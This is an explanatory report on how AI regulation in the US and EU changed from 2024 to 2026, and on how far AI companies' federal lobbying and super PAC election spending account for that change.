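# AI industry lobbying and political spending, and how far they explain the retreat from AI regulation after 2024

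## What changed in AI regulation after 2024?

Between 2024 and 2026 the United States federal government, and to a lesser degree the European Union, withdrew, postponed or weakened rules on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Over the same period, AI companies and their investors spent record sums on lobbying and set up their own committees to campaign in elections. Critics of the industry say companies bought their way out of regulation. Other observers point to new evidence about the risks of AI, the change of government in Washington in January 2025, or economic and geopolitical competition, especially with China. Each explanation must be judged against the full record of laws, orders and vetoes, which includes moves toward regulation as well as away from it.

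Regulatory retreat is the repeal, delay, weakening or blocking of binding rules on AI after 2024, compared with what was in force or well advanced before. President Donald Trump repealed his predecessor's AI order in January 2025. The European Union delayed several duties in its AI Act in 2026, keeping them in place but giving companies more time to comply. Colorado weakened its 2024 AI Act by rewriting it with softer requirements. Blocking targets another government's rules, and in the United States it has mostly meant the federal government trying to stop the states from regulating AI.

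Congress can block state AI laws through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It can displace state rules entirely, or it can set a national minimum and let stricter state laws stand, which is called floor preemption. Much of the argument concerns frontier regulation, meaning rules for the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as duties to test a model, report incidents or submit to audits. Most AI laws deal with other subjects, like deepfakes, so the number of AI laws is a poor measure of how many bind the leading developers.

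### The position in 2023 and 2024

The main federal rule on frontier developers was Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, a written presidential instruction to federal agencies that Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Most of the order directed officials to write guidance, commission studies and run pilot projects. Section 4.2 reached private companies by telling the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or intended to (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). It relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that performed well at dangerous tasks, or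 that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

Companies had to report their current and planned training runs and how they protected them. They also had to report who held the model's weights, the parameters needed to run it, and how those were protected, along with the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition, these requirements covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running continuously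 at its maximum, would take about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations.

Section 4.2 required companies to disclose information, but it set no standard for a model to pass and did not make companies get permission to train or release one. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) calls the Biden administration's push for safety voluntary, which fits much of the order but not its compulsory reporting section. Biden also told senior officials to work towards making AI safety guidelines for critical infrastructure mandatory, and he ordered draft regulations under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

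The EU had gone further by passing a statute, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act as banning some practices outright and requiring risk management, documentation and human oversight for "high-risk" systems. The Act also sets requirements for general-purpose models, with extra ones for models that present systemic risk. The bans applied from February 2025 and the general-purpose provisions from August 2025, so European law on frontier developers was still tightening while American federal policy loosened. A later package of amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed several of the high-risk requirements.

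California came close to creating a third regime. In 2024 its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have had to be able to shut their models down and to send safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. Brice (2024) pointed out in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the bill would have become a de facto national standard because there was no federal statute.

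### The turn

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a threshold based on cost and computing power would cover even basic uses of a large model but miss smaller, specialised models that might be as dangerous, giving the public a "false sense of security". He wanted rules that took account of where a system was used and what decisions it made. He also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The veto is a borderline case of retreat, since it came before 2025 and removed nothing that was in force, but it is included here because the bill needed only his signature to become law.

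Federal policy changed on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, when he signed Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The order opened with complaints about diversity programmes and open borders, and withdrew a batch of Biden's orders, including Order 14110. Trump confirmed the withdrawal of Order 14110 to the Speaker of the House that March in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Because Biden had created the reporting duty by executive order, Trump could end it without a vote in Congress.

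Three days later, the Trump administration replaced it with Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Under the order, three of Trump's advisers were to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever stood in the way of that aim. The agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, and to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed until they had done so. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's own use and purchase of AI, and the advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

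Vice President JD Vance spoke on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, one of a series of intergovernmental meetings that had begun with a focus on safety. He told the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, as Nover (2025) reported in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*. According to The Hill's *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit*, he also warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and asked for a "deregulatory flavor" in the conference's discussions. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in the Associated Press article *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*, interpreted the speech as a rebuke to Europe. The United States and the United Kingdom then declined to sign the summit's declaration. These events changed no rules in Europe or the United States, but they presented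 the new American position to governments that were writing their own rules.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) followed in July. It said that Order 14110 had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", and proposed asking businesses and the public which federal regulations hindered AI. Every agency would then revise or repeal those that did so unnecessarily. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, would review investigations it had opened under Biden to check whether they rested on legal theories that burdened AI innovation. Agencies that awarded AI-related funding would consider a state's AI rules and limit funding where those rules might make it less effective, although the plan added that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws.

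Large parts of the White House plan did not loosen regulation. Trump's advisers wanted tighter export controls on chip-making equipment and wanted to explore location checks on advanced chips to keep them out of countries of concern. They kept a federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and assigned it to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. On one biosecurity measure they went further than Biden. His order had directed agencies that fund life-science research to make grantees buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences, and had suggested a supplier's attestation as proof. The plan called for enforcement instead of voluntary attestation. The federal retreat of 2025 was therefore specifically from duties on AI developers, while other parts of the programme called for more state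 control. The plan was a list of recommendations, so no part of it was binding until an agency acted on it.

### What the states did meanwhile

After the federal government withdrew, the states were the main source of binding American rules, and two of them passed laws on frontier developers within a year. Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025 (Steptoe, *State AI Legislative Tracker*, 2025), exactly a year after the veto. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from such companies.

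New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and with models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable danger of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of at least $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons assistance or loss of control over a model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours or face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law firm Davis Polk compared the two statutes and found them closely aligned, including in their computing threshold, which Biden's since-revoked executive order had also used.

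These laws were an advance on existing law, since no state had placed such duties on frontier developers before, but a retreat from bills that the same legislatures had passed earlier. SB 53 is a transparency statute and lacks the shutdown requirement and liability provisions of the bill that Newsom had vetoed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amended version is narrower and less punitive than the one they had passed that June, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

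The most quoted count of state AI legislation, 1,134 bills introduced and 131 enacted in 2025, comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). CCIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, is a technology trade group that wants Congress to override state AI laws, and it cited the total as evidence that the market is fragmenting. Its figures come from a list last updated on 10 July 2025, so they leave out laws passed later in the year, including both frontier laws. A later tally, *2025 State of State AI Policy* from the tracking service MultiState.ai, covers the full year. It shows that the number of bills nearly doubled, from 634 in 2024 to 1,208 in 2025, while the number of laws enacted rose 45%, from 99 to 144.

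MultiState.ai also sorted the 144 laws by what they do. Sixty-seven restrict deepfakes, 27 contain no mandate (some only set up a study group), and 22 bind only public bodies. The remaining 28 impose specific mandates on private developers or deployers of AI, and most of these cover only one profession or use. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) likewise describes a trend in rules for business away from sweeping frameworks and towards narrower transparency duties. States passed many AI laws in 2025, but few applied to frontier AI companies.

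The pattern stayed mixed in 2026. In May, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI Act with a version based on notices to the people affected. At the time, Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department were suing over the original, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In Connecticut, by contrast, the governor signed a broad AI bill, SB 5, after the trade group CCIA asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

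### A partial federal return

By then, a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws had failed, and Order 14365 had set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single, "minimally burdensome" national standard. But in June Trump moved back towards oversight of frontier models by signing Order 14409. Companies may now submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* concludes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, but that it stops short of licensing or compulsory clearance. Biden had required companies to report, whereas sharing under Trump's order is voluntary. In Congress,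 a bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, paired federal duties for frontier developers with limits on the duties states could impose.

The table marks each step as looser or tighter relative to the rules that would have applied if it had failed. A modest new law therefore counts as tighter, and the veto of a strict bill counts as looser.

| Date | Government | Step | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
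| 30 Oct 2023 | US federal | Biden signs Order 14110, with a reporting duty for large training runs | Tighter |
| 1 Aug 2024 | EU | AI Act enters into force | Tighter |
| 29 Sept 2024 | California | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Looser |
| 20 Jan 2025 | US federal | Trump revokes Order 14110 | Looser |
| 23 Jan 2025 | US federal | Order 14179 starts a review of all actions under the old order | Looser |
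| 11 Feb 2025 | US federal | Vance speaks in Paris | Looser (signal only) |
| 1 July 2025 | US federal | Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium on state AI laws | Tighter (state laws stand) |
| July 2025 | US federal | White House publishes the AI Action Plan | Looser for developers; tighter on chip exports (recommendations) |
| Aug 2025 | EU | Duties on general-purpose models begin to apply | Tighter |
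| 29 Sept 2025 | California | Newsom signs SB 53 | Tighter |
| 11 Dec 2025 | US federal | Order 14365 targets state AI laws | Looser |
| 19 Dec 2025 | New York | Hochul signs the RAISE Act, amended 27 March 2026 | Tighter |
| 20 Mar 2026 | US federal | White House proposes a single national standard | Looser (proposal) |
| 14 May 2026 | Colorado | Notice-based law replaces the 2024 AI Act | Looser |
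| May 2026 or later | Connecticut | Governor signs SB 5 | Tighter |
| 2 June 2026 | US federal | Order 14409 invites testing of frontier models before release | Tighter (voluntary) |
| 23 July 2026 | US federal | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | Tighter for developers, looser on state powers (bill) |
| By Aug 2026 | EU | Regulation 2026/1744 moves the dates of several high-risk duties | Looser |
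| 19 Nov 2026 | US federal | A sponsor of the FRONTIER Act outlines a switch to floor preemption | Tighter (outline only) |
| Early Dec 2026 | US federal | Congress has still passed no statute overriding state AI laws | No change |

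## How much do AI companies spend on federal lobbying, and what do the figures count?

The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $5.75 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to the company totals in Taffe's *AI companies spend record sums on Washington lobbying* (2026). Meta spent more than twice that amount in the same six months. Other published totals for AI lobbying are much higher, reaching almost $130 million for 2025. All these totals come from the same public disclosures. They differ because analysts add up different organisations' reports, and few analysts can separate spending on AI from spending on other subjects.

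Federal lobbying is paid contact with Congress or federal agencies to influence policy. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires those who do it to report their spending every quarter, but its definitions exclude much of what companies spend to influence federal policy.

### Who must report, and what they must disclose

An organisation must report only if someone working for it counts as a lobbyist. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid by a client, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. Preparation and research for a contact count towards the 20%.

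A lobbying contact is a conversation, letter or email with a "covered official" about policy. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president, White House staff, the heads of departments and other political appointees, but not most career civil servants. A company's engineers can therefore discuss a technical standard with an agency's career staff without making a lobbying contact.

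A company that employs a lobbyist must register within 45 days if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. For an outside lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 in income from the client. The guidance gives an example of lobbying work that does not require registration, in which a law firm has two lawyers on one account. One talks to officials but spends only 15% of her time on lobbying, while the other spends 25% of his time on it but never contacts an official. Neither is a lobbyist under the Act, so the firm does not have to register, even if its fees are above the threshold.

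A registered company must file a report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. In it, the company gives one good-faith estimate, rounded to the nearest $10,000, of everything it spent on lobbying. The estimate includes staff pay, overheads, fees to outside firms and the part of any trade association dues that pays for lobbying. It also includes the time that employees who are not lobbyists spend on lobbying, such as a chief executive attending a meeting. The company also lists the general subjects, the specific issues and bills, the chambers and agencies it contacted, and the names of its in-house lobbyists.

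Outside lobbying firms file their own reports showing what each client paid them. The same fee therefore appears in both the client's reported spending and the firm's reported income, so adding the two counts it twice.

A company does not have to divide its spending among the issues it lists or say which side it took, so two companies could lobby for and against the same bill and file identical entries. Strategic advice is exempt if the adviser makes no lobbying contacts. The defence company TurbineOne, for example, uses the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners for its AI messaging, but Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* notes that the firm is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the fees are not disclosed. The standard definition of lobbying also excludes the cost of advertisements urging voters to call their representatives.

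The standard definitions used in federal reports also exclude lobbying of state governments, which have produced most binding AI rules since 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were backing rival bills on frontier developers in the Illinois legislature (Munis, 2026, *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*). Companies may instead choose to report under tax-law definitions, which include state lobbying and appeals to the public, and those that do may not subtract either. Two companies with the same activities can therefore report different totals.

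### Spending by company

The table gives each company's own reported spending, which already includes payments to outside lobbyists. Most of the annual figures come from DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and the quarterly figures come mainly from two 2026 Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*.

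| Company | 2025 ($ million) | Jan–Mar 2026 ($ million) | Apr–June 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Amazon | 17.89 | 4.4 | 4.36 |
| Google (Alphabet) | 13.10 | 2.9 | 3.57 |
| Microsoft | 9.36 | 2.4 | 2.69 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | – | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | just under 3 | 1.02 | 1.20 |

The AI specialists spent very little on lobbying at first. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Anthropic's own federal lobbying registration took effect only on 19 March 2024, so the 2023 sum was probably fees to outside firms. Its first-quarter spending rose from $360,000 in 2025 to $1.56 million in 2026, and OpenAI's rose from $560,000 to $1.02 million. Nvidia, which makes most of its money from AI chips, spent about seven times as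 much in 2025 as in 2024, which implies a 2024 figure of roughly $700,000.

Spending by the older technology companies has not surged in this way. Amazon, Microsoft and the software company Oracle all spent slightly less in 2025 than in 2024. Meta spent $8 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to Axios (2025), and has not matched that since. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company. Over the first nine months of 2026, Meta spent about $19 million, slightly less than in the same months of 2025.

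OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the first. Seven large technology companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Tesla, spent a combined $21.25 million that quarter, almost unchanged from the first, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). The two AI developers' spending was about 15% of that total. Many of the headlines about record AI lobbying result from fast growth from a small base.

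Lobbying is also tiny next to what these companies spend on AI itself. Meta reported about $72 billion of capital spending for 2025, mostly on data centres and the equipment in them. Its $26.29 million of lobbying was about 0.04% of that. Meta could easily afford to spend more, but a small sum can still matter if it buys the attention of the few people who write a bill.

In *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) counted about $7.5 million in lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together in the third quarter of 2026, up 23% on the previous quarter and 61% on the year before. A 23% rise to $7.5 million implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the three companies' own reports for that quarter add up to only $4.42 million. POGO probably added the income of outside lobbying firms to the companies'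 totals, which would count those fees twice. The growth rates may still be roughly right if POGO used the same method throughout, but the $7.5 million is not comparable with the figures above.

### Why the published totals disagree

Bloomberg Government's total of almost $130 million for 2025 comes closest to measuring AI lobbying across the whole economy. Its analysts searched lobbying firms' reports for AI-related words and added up the income on every report that matched. They left out the reports that companies file for themselves, so the total excludes all in-house lobbying.

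A count based on outside firms misses around two-thirds of what three of the largest AI companies spent on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft paid outside firms about $772,000 for work that included AI and spent nearly $2.4 million on lobbying overall, according to Oprysko's *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (2026). Anthropic paid outside firms $490,000 and OpenAI paid $330,000, which was also about a third of each company's total.

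The method also inflates the total, because lobbying firms do not split their income by issue. If a client pays a firm to work on taxes, trade and AI, the whole fee is counted as AI lobbying. Bloomberg Government's search terms are broad too, and include "robotics", "internet of things" and "smart glasses". The two errors work in opposite directions, and the disclosures do not show which is larger.

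Some of the $130 million comes from outside the AI industry. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm and major AI investor, paid about as much, after more than tripling its payments in a year. The American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did. Other clients wanted government contracts. Coretsu, a startup that sells AI tools to the government, spent $610,000 on five lobbying firms in early 2026, more than any client except Microsoft.

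Bloomberg Government's later figures are not directly comparable with this series. In June 2026 it put AI-related income for the first quarter of 2026 at more than $53 million, up 36% from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the $37.2 million it had earlier reported for the fourth quarter of 2025 and called a record. Its analysts must have changed their method or their data, so part of the jump from $37.2 million to $53 million comes from that change.

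Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the role of money in politics, instead adds up all federal lobbying by a list of technology companies, whatever the subject. Its total for 2025 was $71 million for eight companies. Its count for the first half of that year also covered eight: Alphabet, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Snap and X. That list omits Amazon, the second-largest spender in the table. The full-year total must also exclude Amazon, because Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia together spent more than $71 million that year.

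Issue One counted $41.8 million in lobbying spending by 11 companies and their main trade associations in the first half of 2026 (*Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day*, 2026). The same organisations spent $38 million in the first half of 2025, so their spending rose by about 10%. OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of that rise, together adding about $3 million or more. Doubling the $41.8 million to compare it with the $71 million would show a false increase, because the newer total covers more companies, now including Anthropic, and adds the trade associations.

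The total includes some double counting, because companies must already report the lobbying share of their trade association dues, but the effect is small. The associations TechNet and NetChoice together reported only $500,000 in the second quarter. A larger difference comes from how analysts treat subsidiaries. Issue One puts Alphabet's spending for that quarter at $5.3 million, adding together the filings of several subsidiaries, while Axios puts Google's at $3.57 million.

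None of these totals measures only what AI companies spent to influence AI policy. Bloomberg Government's includes many organisations outside the AI industry, and Issue One's includes Meta's lobbying on child safety and TikTok's on its own ownership. The closest figure is the roughly $6 million that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in 2025, because AI is their whole business. That figure still includes lobbying on subjects far removed from safety rules.

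### What the companies lobbied on

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June, which lists 25 general topics and named bills under its main subject heading. Five entries mention export controls, which restrict the sale of chips and other technology abroad, and four concern jobs and the economy. Others cover military procurement, energy for data centres, health care, cybersecurity and children's use of chatbots. Several deal with distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. American developers want to stop foreign rivals from doing this with their models.

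Two of the 25 entries are broad enough to cover frontier regulation directly: one on AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards" and one on AI oversight. A few more might touch on it. Anthropic lobbied on the AI National Security Safeguards Act and on renewing the Defense Production Act, the law Biden used to make developers report their training runs. The FRONTIER Act is not listed because its sponsors introduced it three weeks after the quarter ended.

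Counting entries does not show how Anthropic divided its money or time, because one vague line could cover most of a lobbyist's work. The categories also overlap. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic itself, and the company had to take models offline while it negotiated. Some of its lobbying on export controls was therefore probably about a direct restriction on a frontier developer, though a different kind from a duty to test models or report incidents. Earlier that year, it lobbied on procurement and acceptable use during a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models.

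OpenAI discloses much less. Its report for the last quarter of 2025, on the U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), describes its computer-industry lobbying in one line as "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". Under the official guidance, this description should be detailed enough to inform the public without any other document. Readers can't tell from it whether the company lobbied on safety testing, state laws or neither. Earlier reports were more specific. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* links the company's lobbying to four AI bills from 2023 and 2024, including one on managing AI risks within the federal government and one on deceptive AI content in elections.

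Large technology companies lobby on many subjects besides frontier regulation. Meta's reports for the last quarter of 2025 covered AI regulation, chip exports and children's online safety, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). In other quarters it lobbied on misinformation, digital trade and radio spectrum. Amazon has lobbied on music licensing, satellites and telehealth, and Microsoft on tax and software patents. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) points out that the five largest companies all have wide policy interests. They had most of those interests before anyone proposed rules for frontier models.

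Nvidia's priorities are narrower and mostly concern trade. One of its outside firms reported lobbying on the international semiconductor trade, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. The Trump administration then approved sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China, and lawmakers dropped provisions from the annual defence bill that would have limited those sales. Both decisions concern chip exports, not duties on model developers, so the sevenfold increase in Nvidia's lobbying is weak evidence about the causes of the retreat on frontier regulation.

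Data centres have become a lobbying subject of their own. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group for their developers, spent $123,000 in the first quarter of 2025. Its quarterly spending rose to $360,000 by the third quarter, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, and to $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026. Local opposition to new data centres grew over the same period.

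Preemption is the subject most closely tied to regulatory retreat. It was a dominant theme of AI lobbying in 2025, when Congress considered including it in that summer's tax and spending law, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). But the lobbying reports don't show how much companies spent on it. A company can list this work under a general heading like "artificial intelligence", or under the number of the tax bill, along with everything else it lobbied on in that bill. Neither OpenAI's one-line description nor Anthropic's list of 25 entries mentions preemption by name.

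The share of AI lobbying that concerned frontier regulation is therefore unknown. It was probably a small part of the big technology companies' lobbying, because they lobbied on many other issues. The share could be larger for OpenAI and Anthropic, but their combined spending on all federal lobbying was about $6 million in 2025.

### The lobbyists and their former jobs

Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, by Issue One's count, or about three for every five members of Congress. Alphabet had 111 and Meta had 86. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) gives a first-quarter figure of 307, including 30 from outside firms that represented more than one of the six companies. Many outside lobbyists also have clients in other industries, so the 324 include people who did not work for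 these companies full time.

OpenAI went from three lobbyists in 2023 to 18 in 2024, and Meta added 21 in 2025, according to OpenSecrets. Anthropic named seven in-house lobbyists in its report for the second quarter of 2026. It had hired six more outside firms since late 2025, including Ballard Partners, which has ties to Trump. Anthropic hired them while it was fighting the administration over military contracts and the release of its models, so the hires were at least partly defensive.

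When an organisation first lists a lobbyist for a client, the Act requires it to disclose any covered government post that the person held in the previous 20 years. It can leave out careers in the permanent civil service or state government, and it does not have to repeat the information every quarter. The space for past posts is blank beside all seven names in Anthropic's report, but some of them may still have worked in government. A count of former officials based on one quarter's reports would be too low, and the clearest evidence comes from individual cases.

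Tony Samp, whom ProPublica lists among OpenAI's lobbyists, was a senior policy adviser to Senator Martin Heinrich. OpenAI lobbied on four bills, including Heinrich's CREATE AI Act, which would have given researchers access to shared computing power. Dan Greenwood worked in the White House legislative affairs office during Trump's first term and now heads the defence practice at the lobbying firm BGR Group. BGR's clients included Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia in 2025, when its AI-related income rose 107%. Ryan McConaghy of Forbes Tate Partners is a former adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate.

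Some of the industry's most senior figures also have access to government without lobbyists. By July 2026, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and the investor Marc Andreessen all had seats on a White House advisory council on AI, according to Issue One. A company reports the cost of an executive's time if he lobbies officials on its behalf, but a council seat itself adds nothing to the lobbying totals.

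## How do the AI super PACs work, and what did they win in 2026?

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 election cycle, according to the tracker figures in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). That is more than six times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying between January 2025 and June 2026. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates or coordinate spending with them. The total includes spending by committees that want light regulation of AI and by committees that want more of it, and they spent against each other in some races. Most of the money went to primaries, the elections in which parties choose their candidates. The largest bet on a close race in November failed.

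### The Fairshake model

The AI committees copied Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies and investors funded for the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the model as raising a very large fund, punishing candidates who favour rules the industry opposes, and giving to allies and possible allies in both parties. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) explains that the committees often spend fairly small sums on near-certain winners, which rewards loyalty and gives them a high success rate to advertise.

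Fairshake spent heavily to punish a few politicians. It spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York, and all three lost, according to Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*. Brown was a Democrat in a state that Trump won comfortably, so he might have lost anyway. But the spending still deters other politicians as long as they believe it beat him. Congress later passed a law on stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies pegged to an ordinary currency, and made progress on a wider bill that the cryptocurrency industry wanted, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

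Voters often can't tell which industry paid for the advertisements they see. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Illinois primaries of March 2026, television spots and fliers from AI and crypto committees only occasionally referred to those industries and mostly promised to resist Trump. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One AI network praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Each message was one that voters in the district were likely to welcome, and the candidates knew who had paid for it.

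### Leading the Future

The largest AI network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with a budget of $100 million. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) lists among its backers the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI search company Perplexity. Andreessen Horowitz had also been one of Fairshake's largest donors, and Josh Vlasto, who leads the new network with the Republican consultant Zac Moffatt, is also a Fairshake spokesman. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate voted down eight weeks before the network's launch.

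The network has one super PAC for each party. Think Big backs Democrats and American Mission backs Republicans, and the main committee gave each of them $5 million in 2025. It gave another $5 million to Build American AI, a tax-exempt advocacy group that may campaign on issues and need not publish most of its donors. Such a group can run advertisements that criticise a named candidate's record on AI. If they avoid phrases like "vote against", the group need only report its total income to the tax authorities once a year, according to the news site NOTUS. In 2026 the network added Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centres.

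Leading the Future says it raised $125 million in 2025, but its federal filings show only about $51 million. The main committee reported $50.3 million, almost all of it from four people who gave $12.5 million each: Brockman, his wife Anna, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Conway gave $500,000 directly to Think Big, and Lonsdale's company gave $250,000 to American Mission. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) puts the combined total at $50.8 million. Adding up the three committees' receipts would give about $61 million, but that counts the main committee's transfers to the other two twice.

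The $125 million is the network's own figure, and it includes the nonprofits, which do not file with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). That leaves about $74 million to explain. The network said it had $70 million in cash at the end of 2025, but its super PACs held only about $50 million, so roughly $20 million was probably in the nonprofits. The other $54 million or so must have been either already spent by the nonprofits or promised by donors but not yet paid.

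Promises seem the likelier explanation for most of the gap. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in early 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million*, 2026). Brockman later withdrew a further $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI's staff (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026). If the network had already counted both sums in January, they would account for most of the gap. Outsiders can't check this, because the nonprofits keep their donors private. In any case, the network had much less money for elections than its best-known figure, even though the size of its fund was part of the threat.

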